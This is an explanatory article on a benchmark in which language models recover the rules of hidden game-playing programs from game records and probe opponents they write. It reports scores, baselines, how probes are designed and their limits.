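3. It has 30 steps in which to read files, run analyses and edit its program.
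4. During these steps, it may write up to five opponents of its own, called probes, and watch the hidden program play against them.

The learner can't place the hidden program in a chosen state. It can only write an opponent whose play might lead there.

The score is the action distance, which is 0 if the copy and the hidden program choose the same action and 1 if their actions are completely different or the copy's action is invalid. In BattleSnake, any two different directions have a distance of 1. In RobotRumble, the right type of action in the wrong direction has a distance of 0.5. In poker, folding has a distance of 1 from any other action, while the distance between two raises depends on the logarithms of their sizes. For a player with 1,000 chips, raising 90 instead of 100 gives a distance of about 0.015, while raising 10 instead of 50 gives 0.22.

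The benchmark averages this distance over new games that the hidden program plays. It therefore measures how closely the copy matches the program in states the program reaches, not in states the copy would reach if it were playing.

### How much the models recovered

Of the twelve language models that Rahmani and colleagues tested, GPT-5 did best, removing 72% of the distance between the starting program and the one being copied, and GPT-oss-120b did worst, removing 34%. Complete recovery was rare, and even the model with the most near-perfect copies removed at least 99% of the distance for only seven of the 75 programs.

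These figures use each copy's best round. Depending on the model, 16% to 55% of the copies were worse at the end than in an earlier round, because the learner had replaced a good rule with a bad one. Someone without access to the score might not know which version to keep.

A simple baseline is to pick five other programs from the same game at random and keep the one closest to the hidden program. Its mean distance across the games was 0.35, compared with 0.15 for GPT-5. In RoboCode, however, the baseline's distance was 0.10. GPT-5 reached 0.08, but three other models did worse than the baseline, with distances between 0.16 and 0.19. Many RoboCode programs apparently behave alike, so a low distance in that game is weak evidence that a model has found the hidden program's rules.

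The software around the model also affected the results. With a minimal set of tools and low reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 had a mean distance of 0.15. Switching to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lowered it to 0.12, and high reasoning effort lowered it to 0.08, which removed 83% of the original distance. All the tested models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

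Some low scores reflect poor programming more than poor inference. GPT-oss-120b submitted code that failed during evaluation in 23% of its runs, and in one run it used up its steps on an analysis script that kept failing with the same error.

The rankings are also uncertain, since most models had only one attempt at each hidden program. The researchers ran one model, Gemma 4 31B, five times on all 75 programs and measured how closely the runs agreed on which were hard to copy. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the runs scored 0.85 for poker and 0.81 for BattleSnake, but 0.41 for RoboCode, 0.19 for RobotRumble and 0.07 for Halite. Small differences between models in the last three games may therefore be due to chance.

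### What makes a good probe

In one BattleSnake run, GPT-5 designed an experiment to infer a hidden program's rules. It started with the states where its own program and the hidden one disagreed, then wrote a probe that chose among safe moves in a fixed order, so that any variation in the hidden snake's behaviour would be easier to interpret. In the records, the hidden snake seemed to be heading for food, but in one state it went up where GPT-5's food-chasing rule predicted left.

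GPT-5 checked the full board for an explanation, such as an obstacle. To test whether the snake had a rule for ties, it also looked for a state in which a vertical and a horizontal move would both bring the snake closer to the food. It concluded that the snake rules out unsafe moves, heads for the nearest food and prefers vertical moves in a tie. It put this rule into its program and planned to check it against the next round of games.

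The choice of state matters because in most states the snake's move doesn't show which rule it follows. The table adds a third possible rule, that the snake first closes the longer of the two distances. Both moves in the table are assumed to be safe, since otherwise the safety rule could explain the choice.

| Position of the food | Vertical first | Horizontal first | Longer distance first |
|---|---|---|---|
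| 3 squares left | Left | Left | Left |
| 2 left and 3 up | Up | Left | Up |
| 3 left and 2 up | Up | Left | Left |

Observing the snake in a thousand states like the first would not show how it handles ties. One observation in each of the other two kinds of state is enough to identify the rule, if the rule is one of these three and the snake always follows it. In general, an experiment with two equally likely outcomes halves the number of candidates, so ten such experiments can identify one rule among about a thousand.

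A tester should write down the competing rules and their predictions before looking for a state where the predictions differ. The harder part may be getting the agent into that state. A BattleSnake probe can eat the nearest food so that the hidden snake has to head for another piece, or it can just stay alive. GPT-5 designed one probe to avoid walls and occupied squares because longer games would produce more varied states. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted probes that did nothing, which gives the hidden snake little to react to.

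A rule that passes such a test can still be wrong elsewhere. In another BattleSnake excerpt, GPT-5 saw its distance get worse in round 4 and suspected its latest change, which favoured vertical moves.

### Whether probing helped

Rahmani and colleagues compared four models with and without probes. The table shows the mean action distance across the five games, so lower is better.

| Model | Records only | Records and probes |
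|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Probing helped in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game, but most of the gains were small. It sometimes made results worse. For example, GPT-5.4-mini's distance in BattleSnake rose from 0.21 to 0.32. The researchers conclude that probing helps only models that can design useful probes and write working code for them.

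DeepSeek's gain is less certain than it looks in the table. About a quarter of it comes from poker, where the mean distance without probes was 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.24. One failed run with a distance of 1 and 14 runs averaging 0.057 would produce these figures, so a single failed run might explain the whole difference in poker. Another third of the gain comes from Halite, the game with the least consistent results.

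The passive records already came from games against 20 different opponents per round, which gave the learner far more variety than repeated games against one opponent would have. The small effect of experiments therefore doesn't show that they are unimportant. They help most when ordinary play never distinguishes between the rules that still fit the records.

The researchers also tried a method based on ROTE, by Jha and colleagues. A model wrote five separate programs from one round of records, and a formula chose the one that fitted best, with a slight preference for short code. An extra 100 lines counted as much as an extra 0.001 of distance. GPT-5's mean distance was 0.23 with this method and 0.16 when it revised one program over several rounds of records. This favours revision, but it isn't a full test of ROTE, which combines the predictions of many programs.

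### Using the recovered code to win

An imperfect copy of an opponent's program may still help to beat it. In another experiment, five language models wrote programs to beat the hidden programs in four of the games, with five rounds to improve them. The models received either the rules of the game alone, the rules and the recovered copy, or the opponent's real code. All five won more often with the copy than without it, and most often with the real code.

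Models that did badly without the real code gained the most from seeing it. GPT-5 already won often, and its advantage from seeing the code shrank as it learned from earlier rounds. The advantage lasted for weaker models such as DeepSeek v3.2.

The experiment used only the five programs in each game that the models had recovered best, so it probably overstates the value of a typical copy. It also never gave the challenger working code from an unrelated player for comparison. A weak model might have gained partly from seeing a competent program for the game, regardless of whose rules it contained.

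### Rare states and opponents that adapt

An average distance can be small even when a copy gets the most important rule wrong. If the right and wrong rules differ in only one state in 200, the mistake adds at most 0.005 to the distance, even if that state decides the game. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge this and add that different programs may behave almost identically in any limited number of games. A close match therefore identifies a group of similar policies rather than the original code.

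The hidden programs also made the task easier than it would often be in practice, because they stayed the same throughout, did not react to being studied and had no incentive to hide their strategy. A human poker player who noticed an opponent making strange bets to test them could change strategy, or respond misleadingly until the stakes were higher. The learner would then have an accurate record of how the player behaves when tested, but could not rely on it to predict their play in high-stakes hands.
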